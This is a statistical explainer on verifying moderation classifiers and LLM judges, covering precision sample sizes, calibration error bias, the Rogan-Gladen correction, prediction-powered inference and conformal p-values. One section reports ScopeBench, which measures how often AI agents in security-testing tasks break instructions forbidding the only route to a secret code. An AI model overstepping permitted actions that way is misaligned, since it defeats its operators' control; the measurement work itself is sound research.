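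### Why the numbers are 299 and 473

Someone who claims a precision of "at least 99 percent" needs only a lower limit, so the whole 5 percent risk of error can go on that side. If the true precision were exactly 99 percent, the chance that n randomly chosen flags are all correct would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. If reviewers check 299 randomly chosen flags and find no errors, the operator can therefore claim at least 99 percent precision with 95 percent confidence.

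If the plan allows one error, the chance of passing with a true precision of 99 percent is

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

which first falls below 5 percent at n = 473. The next table continues the calculation, and adds the chance that a classifier that really is better than 99 percent passes each test.

| Errors allowed | Flags to check | Chance of passing if true precision is 99.5% | Chance of passing if it is 99.9% |
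|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

A classifier with 99.5 percent precision fails the 299-flag test nearly four times in five, so failing the test doesn't show that precision is below 99 percent. An operator who expects precision to be only slightly above the target should plan to check a much larger sample.

Smaller samples support weaker claims. According to Collins's tables, 100 correct flags out of 100 support only a claim of "at least 97.0 percent". A sample of 500 flags can contain one error and still support a 99 percent claim, but not two. A 99.9 percent claim requires 2,995 items without a failure, according to the Python library `reliability`.

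These calculations are easy to misread. *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a Process Excellence Network column for quality managers, correctly gives 299 as the exact figure, but also states that after 100 clean tests there is a 36.8 percent probability that the failure rate exceeds 1 percent. The calculation actually shows that if the failure rate were 1 percent, 100 tests would all be clean about 37 percent of the time. The probability that the failure rate exceeds 1 percent also depends on what was known about the classifier beforehand.

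The auditor must fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance. A rule that allows no errors in 299 checked flags has a 5 percent risk of passing a classifier that is exactly at 99 percent, and so does a rule that allows one error in 473. An auditor who finds one error in the first 299 flags and then extends the sample to 473 is using the second rule as a fallback, which raises the risk to 7.6 percent.

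### Why the highest scores are the hardest to verify

Operators attach their most drastic automatic penalties to the highest scores, where errors are so rare that estimating their rate takes a large sample. If 3 percent of the items scored 0.99 are allowed content, about one in five samples of 100 such items will still contain at most one error. An auditor could easily take this for confirmation of the score. According to McGrath and Burke, estimating an error rate of 1 percent to within 0.4 percentage points takes 2,400 to 3,300 labels, depending on the type of interval. Estimating an error rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.04 points takes ten times as many.

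High-scoring flags may also be scarce. In the earlier example, at most 909 of the million items can be flags with a calibrated score of 0.99. An auditor who sampled from all items at random would have to label about 329,000 of them to find 299 with that score. An auditor with access to the scores can avoid this by sampling only within the top range.

A low ECE can't replace this check, because errors can cancel even within one group of similar scores. Suppose half the items in the group from 0.9 to 1.0 score 0.91, the other half score 0.99, and 95 percent of each half are violations. The average score and the share of violations are both 0.95, so the group adds nothing to the ECE. But 5 percent of the items scored 0.99 are not violations, which is five times the 1 percent that their score implies.

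Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, grouping scores can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They construct a case in which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is smaller in practice. They rescaled an image classifier's scores with Platt scaling and measured the error on 25,000 other images. With the customary 15 groups, the error was about 0.02, but measuring with finer groups showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

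Small samples bias the ECE in the opposite direction, upward. In a group of 20 items that each have a true probability of 0.9, the observed rate differs from 90 percent by about 5 percentage points on average, by chance alone. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times with 200 items and 15 groups of equal width, and the measured ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because any deviation raises their measured error.

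*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) splits the total bias into a part due to grouping and a part due to the limited sample. Finer groups reduce the grouping bias but increase the sampling bias, so an auditor can't remove both by changing the number of groups. Roelofs and colleagues found that groups with equal numbers of items give less biased estimates than groups of equal width. They recommend two corrected estimators, one of which subtracts the estimated chance error from each group.

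These biases can change decisions. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of rescaling the scores of ten image classifiers. Choosing by the ordinary ECE led to the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, while choosing by one of the corrected estimators did so for seven. The same problem affects moderation studies. Hu reports a 95 percent interval of 0.110 to 0.145 for the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B, narrow enough to separate it from the worst models. But the interval comes from resampling the same items, so it reflects chance variation and doesn't correct for bias.

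### Which flags to check

The formulas for precision assume a simple random sample, in which every flag has the same chance of selection. Reviewers who check the flags at the top of a queue, or those that users have appealed, do not have a random sample, and no interval corrects for that.

A stratified sample divides the flags into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 flags have high scores and 2,000 have lower ones. Reviewers check 200 of each and find 198 and 160 correct, or 99 and 80 percent. The estimate must weight each group by its share of all flags:

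0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.952

Pooling the 400 labels without weights would give 89.5 percent, because the sample overrepresents low-scoring flags. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a simple random sample of 400, because more of the labels go to groups where errors are common. Sampling by group also gives a separate precision for each group. The Clopper-Pearson and Wilson formulas apply only within a group, so the weighted total needs its own interval.

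In score-weighted sampling, each item's chance of selection depends on its score, and each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 items. This puts more of the labels on uncertain or risky items without dividing items into fixed groups, but a few items with large weights can dominate the estimate.

Flags from the same user or conversation often share the same error. If a classifier misreads one user's slang, it may wrongly flag all of that user's messages. When an auditor samples users and checks every flag on each, the effective sample size is approximately

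n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of flags per user and ρ is the correlation between errors on flags from the same user. With 300 flags from 30 users and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is about 55 flags. Even if all 300 are correct, they support a precision of only about 95 percent. A sample with no errors can't reveal the correlation, so the auditor has to take it from earlier data. Drawing individual flags at random from the whole platform avoids the problem for that set of flags, though not for next month's, which may come from other users.

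The choice of threshold can also bias the result. Suppose an operator tries 20 settings of a classifier, each on a separate sample of 100 flags, and every setting has a true precision of 97 percent. The chance that at least one setting gets all 100 flags right is 62 percent. If the operator adopts that setting and reports its precision on the same sample, the figure is three points too high. Testing all the thresholds on one shared sample gives overlapping results, which makes a lucky outcome less likely but doesn't remove the bias. Operators can avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on one labelled sample and measuring precision on another. Kumar and colleagues took the same precaution, using one set of pictures to fit the scores, another to choose the groups and a third to measure the error.

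### The violations that nobody flagged

Many moderation teams review only flagged items, since those already arrive in a queue. This measures precision but not sensitivity. In the earlier example, reviewers who checked all 10,890 flags would find the 900 true violations. Sensitivity would be 90 percent if the classifier missed 100 other violations and 9 percent if it missed 9,100, but the labels on the flags would be the same in both cases. A team judged only on precision can therefore improve its score by raising the threshold and letting more violations through.

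To learn about misses, reviewers must label a random sample of unflagged items. If there are 100 misses among 989,110 unflagged items, a sample of 10,000 would contain one on average, and none 36 percent of the time. If reviewers find none, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 300 missed violations. Together with the 900 violations that the classifier caught, this supports a sensitivity of at least 75 percent. That is a weak result for 10,000 labels, but it rules out the figure of 9 percent.

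According to McGrath and Burke's table, estimating the number of misses to within 40 percent takes about 240,000 labels. At 30 seconds per item, this is 2,000 hours of work, or about a year for one reviewer. The estimate would narrow the classifier's sensitivity to between 87 and 94 percent. Screening more traffic with the classifier doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows, for the related problem of correcting a violation rate, that the number of human labels still limits accuracy even when there are very many automatic verdicts.

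Scores can make the search more efficient. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed violations are among the 10,000 unflagged items with the highest scores. If reviewers check 2,000 of these, they will find about 16 violations, which gives a usable estimate for that group. If they check 8,000 of the remaining 979,110 items and find nothing, up to about 370 violations could still be there. If they find one, the estimate for those items is about 122 violations. Sampling by score helps find violations that the classifier almost caught, but those it scores very low take as much checking to find as before.

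Operators can also insert known violations and count how many the classifier flags. This takes much less work, but it measures sensitivity to the inserted violations, which may be easier to recognise than the real ones that get through.

### Whether anyone can afford the labels

A large platform may have 20 policies and operate in 30 languages, which makes 600 combinations. Testing a 99 percent claim for each one would take 299 flags, or 179,400 in total. At one minute per flag, reviewers would need nearly 3,000 hours, and they would have to start again whenever the model changed. In a small language, a rarely broken policy may not produce 299 flags in a year. This also assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.

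Pooling the languages reduces the number of labels needed but can hide a failure in one of them. If one language supplies 1 percent of the flags and half of its flags are wrong, overall precision can still be 99 percent, as long as the other languages reach 99.5 percent. Language models can label items at far lower cost than people, as they do at Pinterest, but someone must then measure their errors against human labels.

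The objection is strongest against demanding 99 percent everywhere. Collins calculates that a claim of at least 90 percent needs only 29 checked flags with no errors, or 46 with one. Checking 29 flags for each of 600 combinations would mean 17,400 flags, or 290 hours of work. An operator could use this standard for flags that only lead to human review, and keep the 299-flag test for policies under which the system suspends accounts automatically.

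Defenders of calibrated scores can reply that fitting a curve takes fewer labels, since every label helps to determine the whole curve. Kumar and colleagues confirm that, for a given accuracy, the number of labels that histogram binning needs grows in proportion to the number of different scores it can return, while the number that Platt scaling needs does not. But Platt scaling needs fewer labels because it assumes a shape for the curve, and its error can't be measured reliably afterwards. Kumar and colleagues' own method fits a curve first and then replaces the scores in each group with the group's average, which limits the number of different scores. On one image dataset, its calibration error was 35 percent lower than histogram binning's.

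A moderation service could do the same and return one of, say, ten scores. Reviewers could then check a random sample of the items with the highest score, which would make "99 percent" a claim about a specific group of flags. If a language has too few labels even for this, the operator has no measured basis for automatic penalties at 99 percent confidence. It can send those flags to reviewers instead, and their decisions will gradually supply the labels needed to measure precision.

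## Confidence intervals on the rate of violations when the classifier errs

A developer who wants to know how often its AI agent breaks the rules may have 100,000 transcripts but only enough money for people to read a few hundred. The cheap solution is to run an LLM judge over all the transcripts and publish the share it flags. That share includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. The developer can correct for both with a labelled sample, though the corrected rate usually has a much wider interval than the uncorrected one.

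### How errors distort the raw flag rate

Let θ be the true share of violations (the prevalence), q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge flags a share q1 of the violations and, wrongly, a share 1 − q0 of the allowed items. The share of all items that it flags is therefore

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0)

This is a straight line. It starts at the false-positive rate when there are no violations, and it rises more slowly than the true rate. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, it gives these values:

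| True violation rate | Share flagged |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 46.0% |

The raw flag rate is too high when violations are rare and too low when they are common. False positives and false negatives cancel only when θ equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 16.7 percent for this judge. Most policies are violated far less often than that, so the raw flag rate will usually be too high.

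The flag rate also understates changes in the true violation rate. If the developer improves the agent and the true rate halves from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the flag rate falls only from 2.9 to 2.4 percent, because most of the flags were false alarms and those remain.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which raise the same problem when used to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges. The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise if there were no violations. The denominator is the judge's flag rate on violations minus its flag rate on allowed items, so the method works only if the judge flags violations more often than allowed items.

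Suppose the judge flags 3 percent of the 100,000 transcripts. Reviewers have measured its sensitivity as 0.90 on 200 known violations and its specificity as 0.98 on 500 allowed items. The corrected rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 = 0.0114

or about 1.1 percent. By this estimate, about 1,980 of the 3,000 flags are false alarms, and the judge missed about 110 violations.

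The usual 95 percent interval for the flag rate runs from 2.9 to 3.1 percent. An interval for the corrected rate has to allow for chance errors in all three measured quantities. With n transcripts, m0 labelled allowed items and m1 labelled violations, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets cover the uncertainty in the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity, in that order. Each has the form x(1 − x)/n, the variance of a proportion x measured on n items. The factor (1 − θ)² gives errors in specificity nearly their full weight when violations are rare, because almost every item is then an allowed item that the judge could wrongly flag. The factor θ² makes errors in sensitivity almost irrelevant. In the example, the terms contribute very unequally:

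| Source of uncertainty | Measured on | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag rate | 100,000 transcripts | 0.75% |
| Specificity | 500 allowed items | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity | 200 violations | 0.15% |

The standard error is 0.71 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.25 to 2.5 percent. A rate can't be negative, so the developer would report 0 to 2.5 percent. This interval is more than ten times as wide as the naive interval, and the two don't overlap.

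Like the Wald interval, this formula is unreliable in small samples and leaves no uncertainty about an error rate when the sample contains no errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group, and about two flags and two non-flags to the transcripts. In the example, the specificity becomes 491/502, or 97.8 percent, and the sensitivity 181/202, or 89.6 percent. These give a rate of 0.93 percent, and a further small correction moves the centre of the interval to 0.90 percent. With a margin of 1.46 points, the adjusted interval runs from 0 to about 2.4 percent.

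Simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* support the adjusted interval. The simulated judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each run used 1,000 test items and 200 labelled items, and there were 10,000 runs for each of 21 true rates. At all 21 rates, the adjusted interval contained the true rate in close to 95 percent of runs. The naive interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates.

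### Why the allowed items determine the width

The judge wrongly flagged 10 of the 500 allowed items, which gives the specificity of 98 percent. Another 500 items could easily have produced 5 or 15 false flags. With 5, the corrected rate would be 2.2 percent, and with 15 it would be zero. The Wilson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.1 to 3.6 percent. Its upper end is higher than the share of transcripts that the judge flagged, so the data don't rule out that every flag is false.

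Judging ten million transcripts instead of 100,000 would leave the margin at 1.38 points, and labelling 2,000 violations instead of 200 would make no visible difference. But labelling 5,000 allowed items instead of 500 would narrow the interval to 0.7 to 1.6 percent.

A systematic error in the specificity is just as harmful. If the measured specificity is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate is off by about 1.1 points, which is as large as the rate itself. A one-point error in sensitivity changes the corrected rate by about 0.01 points. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prove that when failures are rare, a wrong false-positive rate also causes most of the bias in a method that fits all the rates together.

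A developer can choose how to divide its labels between the two groups. The rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is to label about

(1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

allowed items for every violation, after a small pilot sample to get rough values of q0 and q1. In the example this is about 14 to 1. Of 700 labels, roughly 45 should go to violations and 655 to allowed items, which would reduce the margin from 1.39 to 1.22 points.

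When violations are rarer than the judge's false alarms, chance can push the flag rate below 1 − q0 and make the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. It applies the correction to a classifier that decides whether pairs of comments on scientific papers are similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1 percent on 70 labelled pairs and a specificity of 96.8 percent on 94. To compute intervals, it resamples the papers, draws random values of sensitivity and specificity, and applies the correction, repeating this 10,000 times. Setting negative results to zero is sensible for a single report, but it makes an average of many reports too high because it removes some of the negative errors and leaves the positive ones.

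The correction also becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes violations from allowed items, because its denominator is then close to zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction with a denominator of about 0.44. An alternative that calibrates the judge's continuous scores against human labels gave intervals nine times narrower than the correction did.

The correction can't be computed when a check never flags anything, because the check then has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an automatic quality check that their company, Lumivate, ran on its food-ordering agent. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Because of an engineering mistake, Lumivate's software ignored an LLM judge's notes of suspected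 faults when it decided whether a conversation passed. The judge had noted suspected faults in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations.

### Whether the judge is worth using

The developer in the example could instead have people read 700 randomly chosen transcripts, without using the judge. At a true rate of 1.1 percent, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points. The margin for the corrected judge was 1.4 points, even though that estimate used 100,000 automatic verdicts in addition to the same number of human labels.

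*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the corrected judge does better than people alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both q, and both the labelled sample and the number of automatic verdicts are large, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

When half the items are violations, a judge that is right 85.4 percent of the time is good enough. The judge must be right 93 percent of the time when 10 percent of items are violations, and 99 percent of the time when 1 percent are. For rare violations, the judge's error rate must be about as low as the violation rate. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better, was accurate enough for that task. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

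Labels from a random sample are not always available. At a rate of 1.1 percent, reviewers would have to read about 17,600 random transcripts to find 200 violations. A developer who has 200 labelled violations has probably collected them over time, taken them from a benchmark or written them, and so can't use them to estimate the rate directly. The developer can still use them to measure the judge's sensitivity, if the judge is as likely to detect them as it is to detect real violations.

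### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed another way to combine the two kinds of data in 2023, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It starts with the judge's flag rate on all the transcripts and subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the human labels in a random sample:

estimate = judge's flag rate − average of (judge's verdict − human label)

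Each verdict or label counts as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the labels is the judge's net error. The method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes the interval wider but not invalid. That guarantee fails if the developer trained the judge on the same labels, because the judge then makes fewer mistakes on those items than on new ones.

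Suppose reviewers label another 700 transcripts, drawn at random from the same source as the 100,000. They find 8 violations, of which the judge flagged 7, and 692 allowed transcripts, of which it flagged 14. The judge's 21 flags exceed the 8 violations by 13, so its average excess is 13/700, or 1.86 percentage points. The estimate is 3.00 − 1.86 = 1.14 percent.

The variance is again a sum, with one part from the flag rate and one from the correction:

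p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the differences)/m

where m is the number of labelled transcripts. The judge disagreed with the reviewers 15 times in 700, which gives a margin of 1.08 points. That is worse than using the 8 violations in 700 labels alone. The judge's 14 false alarms add more noise to the correction than its 7 correct flags remove.

A later version, PPI++, solves this problem by giving the judge less weight:

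estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all transcripts − flag rate in the sample)

If the random sample contains more flags than usual, it probably also contains more violations, and the second term adjusts for that. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. Here the variance is lowest at λ = 0.33, because only about a third of the flags are violations.

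The next table compares the methods on these 700 labels. The methods all give the same estimate because the judge flagged exactly 3 percent of the sample too.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.14% | 0 to 2.40% |
| PPI | 1.14% | 0.06 to 2.22% |
| Human labels only | 1.14% | 0.36 to 1.93% |
| PPI++ | 1.14% | 0.48 to 1.81% |

The benefit of the judge under PPI++ depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, which Shen and colleagues write as

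ρ² = (q0 + q1 − 1)² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

In the sample, the judge's verdicts explain about 28 percent of the variation in the reviewers' labels. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a good predictor reduces the number of labels needed by roughly the share of the variation it explains, so the 100,000 verdicts reduce it by about 28 percent. Without them, reviewers would need to read about 970 transcripts instead of 700 for the same margin of error. If the judge's false-positive rate were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, the reduction would be about 80 percent.

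All the intervals in the table are rough, because they use the normal approximation and the sample contains only 8 violations. The Wilson interval for the human labels alone is 0.6 to 2.2 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the approximation would fail, because about half of random samples of 700 would contain no violations. For those samples, the best computed λ would be zero, and PPI++ would give a rate of 0 percent with an interval of zero width.

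Using a model to choose which items to label doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops such a method and reports that, on a dataset of rare events, the intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

### How the estimators compare in tests

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods in theory, in simulations and on real votes. It proves that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator for every imperfect judge that is better than chance, if the labels come from a random sample of the same data. PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI, and no other standard method can do better than PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts.

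Two other methods perform as well as it does. Maximum likelihood finds the violation rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best fit all the data. The other method, based on the efficient influence function, replaces each classifier verdict with the share of reviewed items with that verdict that were violations.

The simulations computed 90 percent intervals from 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. Naive intervals often missed the true rate. Intervals from the corrected methods contained it about as often as they should, though Rogan-Gladen intervals were so wide that they contained it more often than necessary. PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than PPI intervals. When the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

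For real data, Chen and colleagues used votes on Chatbot Arena between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random tenth of the votes as labelled, estimated how often people preferred Claude, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---:|
| Raw judge verdicts | as low as 0% | not comparable |
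| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++, maximum likelihood and influence function | close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |

A Rogan-Gladen interval 76 points wide is too wide to be useful, even though it is correct. The judges were poor, however. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, and guessing would give 1. Each test also had only 41 to 49 labelled votes. The ordinary formula applied to those votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so even the best methods seem to have gained nothing from judges this weak.

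The simulations in this comparison included no violation rate below 10 percent and no judge that was right more than 80 percent of the time. The example above has a better judge and a rate of about 1 percent. The corrected methods rank in the same order there, but the Rogan-Gladen interval is only about twice as wide as the PPI++ interval.

When labels are scarce, a developer can also limit the fit to plausible values of the judge's true- and false-positive rates. Shen and colleagues use the labelled sample to set a range for each rate, then apply maximum likelihood within those ranges. On SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying unsafe answers from language models, this lowered the mean squared error of the estimated unsafe rate by around 9 percent. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered it by more than 30 percent when there were few labels. Limiting the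 rates introduces a small bias, and if the ranges exclude the true values, the bias remains however much data the developer adds.

### When the labelled sample comes from different data

The comparison by Chen and colleagues assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the items under study. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers Rogan-Gladen because it does not need this assumption, and claims that its estimate stays unbiased even when the labelled sample differs from the test data.

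The original example shows the advantage of Rogan-Gladen. The labelled sample had 200 violations and 500 allowed items, a far higher share of violations than in the transcripts. The judge missed 20 of the violations and wrongly flagged 10 of the allowed items, so it raised 10 fewer flags than there were violations. PPI would therefore add 10/700, or 1.4 points, to the 3 percent flag rate and report 4.4 percent. Rogan-Gladen would report 1.1 percent. It uses sensitivity measured only on violations and specificity measured only on allowed items, so the sample's proportions don't affect its estimate.

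*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this independently by changing the mix of labels while keeping the test data fixed. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007. The study's own method, which relies on calibrated scores, was off by 0.14 in either direction at the most extreme mixes.

But the claim holds only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of data. Using the same model and prompt each time doesn't guarantee this, because specificity is an average over many kinds of allowed items. Suppose 95 percent of allowed transcripts are routine and the judge wrongly flags 0.5 percent of them. The other 5 percent involve computer security, and the judge wrongly flags 30.5 percent of those. The overall false-positive rate is then 2 percent.

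If security work grows to 8 percent of allowed transcripts the next month, the false-positive rate rises to 2.9 percent and the flag rate rises from 3.0 to 3.9 percent, even though the judge hasn't changed. A developer who still uses a specificity of 0.98 will report that violations have nearly doubled, from 1.1 to 2.1 percent, although the agent behaved as before. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, because it allows only for chance errors in measuring the old specificity.

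*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges the problem and suggests measuring error rates separately for different kinds of items, correcting each group and combining the results. This works for differences the developer has thought of, but every group needs its own labelled allowed items, which are already the scarcest resource. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied its error rates to a kind of comparison missing from its labelled sample, and calls the assumption that they carry over "plausible but untested". A later section covers how much sensitivity and specificity change between domains.

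Rogan-Gladen and calibrated scores thus rely on different things staying constant. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes two assumptions a user can choose between when a classifier returns scores. The first is that the share of violations at each score, which calibration provides, stays the same. The second is that the distribution of scores stays the same among violations and among allowed items. A change in prevalence alone breaks the first assumption, as with the rescaled scores discussed earlier, but not the second. A developer who can label a fresh random sample needs neither assumption and can use PPI++.

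### The correction in ScopeBench

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from the security company dreadnode, uses the correction to measure how often AI agents exceed their permissions. In each of 30 tasks, an agent tests a website's security and has to find a secret code, but its instructions forbid the only way to reach it. An agent that submits the code has certainly broken the rules. An agent that doesn't submit it may have broken them too, for example by trying a forbidden address that turned out to be blocked, so an LLM judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 reads the remaining transcripts.

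Let m be the share of transcripts with a proven violation and q the share of the rest that the judge flags. The unadjusted violation rate is m + (1 − m) × q. The adjusted rate replaces q with its Rogan-Gladen correction:

m + (1 − m) × (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To measure the judge's errors, an expert labelled 100 of the unproven transcripts without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 50 of them, of which 36 contained a violation. None of the other 50 did. Weighted to match the share of transcripts the judge actually flagged, these labels give a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 90.5 percent.

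Caldwell and colleagues report the share of transcripts that stayed within the rules. The table converts their results for four of the eight models.

| Model | Proven violations | Unadjusted rate (95% interval) | Adjusted rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% (52.2 to 78.3) | 61.9% (47.0 to 76.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% (18.3 to 42.8) | 22.6% (9.2 to 36.8) |
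| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.4% | 24.4% (13.3 to 36.7) | 16.5% (4.4 to 30.2) |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% (7.2 to 20.6) | 4.4% (0.6 to 13.3) |

Each model produced 180 transcripts, but they came from only 30 tasks, so Caldwell and colleagues resampled whole tasks to compute the intervals. If the transcripts were independent, the unadjusted interval for Opus 4.8 would be about 13 percentage points wide instead of 24.

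Caldwell and colleagues treat the proven violations and the unadjusted rate as their main results. They treat the adjusted rate as a sensitivity analysis, to check how much the conclusions depend on the judge's errors. The adjustment doesn't change the large differences between models, such as the one between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but it matters much more for models with few violations.

For Trinity, the judge flagged 16 of the 172 unproven transcripts, or 9.3 percent, slightly less than the 9.5 percent that a judge with a specificity of 90.5 percent would flag if there were no violations. The corrected rate is therefore negative, so the formula sets it to zero and all 16 flags count as false alarms. Yet the expert found that 72 percent of the judge's flags were correct across all models. If that share also applied to Trinity, 11 or 12 of the 16 would be real violations. Which estimate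 is more accurate depends on whether the judge's specificity or its precision varies less across models, and 100 labels spread over eight models are too few to determine that.

The judge's specificity also varied between samples. On an earlier set of 100 transcripts, labelled by five people, it was 65.4 percent, because the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 26 transcripts that the majority considered allowed. In eight of those nine cases, one or two of the five people had also seen a violation. If Caldwell and colleagues had used the 65.4 percent figure, the adjusted rate for six of the eight models would have fallen to the rate of proven violations alone, and Sonnet 4.6's adjusted rate would have been 47 percent instead of 62.

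The sensitivity of 100 percent is uncertain because the expert checked only 50 of the 882 transcripts that the judge left unflagged. The expert found no violations in those 50, but by the calculation for samples without errors, up to 5.8 percent of the 882, or about 51 transcripts, could still contain violations. Since roughly 238 of the judge's 331 flags were correct, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 82 percent. The adjusted rates would then be too low, though by less than the change in specificity would move them.

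## The view that guarantees should not depend on the model being right

Platt scaling assumes a shape for the calibration curve, and many of the intervals described so far rely on approximations that fail when violations are rare. Conformal methods, which Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, need neither. They can turn any score, even from a model that is overconfident or barely better than guessing, into a statement with a proven error rate. If the model is poor, the statement is less useful, but the error rate still holds.

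The proofs hold for samples of any size. Statisticians call the guarantees distribution-free because the proofs don't assume that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. An operator who rents a guard model and knows nothing about how it works can still establish an error rate for it, using only its scores and a labelled sample.

### Ranking a new item among allowed ones

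The simplest conformal method compares a new item with items that reviewers have already found to be allowed:

1. Collect n allowed items that the developer did not use to train the classifier.
2. Record the classifier's score for each of them.
3. Score the new item and count how many of the n items score at least as high.
4. Compute the conformal p-value, p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

With 99 allowed items, a new item that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01, the smallest possible. If four of the 99 score at least as high, the p-value is 0.05.

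If the new item is also allowed and comes from the same source, it is one of 100 allowed items that are equally likely to have the highest score, so its chance of having it is 1 in 100. Only the order of the scores matters, so it makes no difference whether the top score is 0.51 or 0.999999. An operator who flags items with a p-value of 0.01 will, on average, wrongly flag at most 1 percent of allowed items. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to find unusual items of any kind, but it treats low scores as suspicious and so counts in the other direction.

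The guarantee holds even if the classifier returns random numbers. Such a classifier would flag 1 percent of allowed items, which meets the guarantee, but it would be useless to the operator because it would also flag only 1 percent of violations.

"99 percent confidence" in this sense means that the method limits false flags to 1 percent of allowed items, not that a flag has a 99 percent chance of being right. The classifier in the first section's worked example wrongly flagged 1 percent of allowed items, the most this method permits, and only 8 percent of its flags were correct.

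The 1 percent is also an average over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. By a formula that Bates and colleagues cite, an operator with 99 calibration items has a 37 percent chance of a false-positive rate above 1 percent and a 14 percent chance of a rate above 2 percent. With 1,600 items, there is still about a 3 percent chance that the rate exceeds 1.5 percent.

Bates and colleagues propose a correction that makes the p-values larger. With 1,000 calibration items, it raises the smallest possible value from 0.001 to about 0.005. In return, at least 90 percent of operators who use the correction will have a false-positive rate within the stated limit at every threshold.

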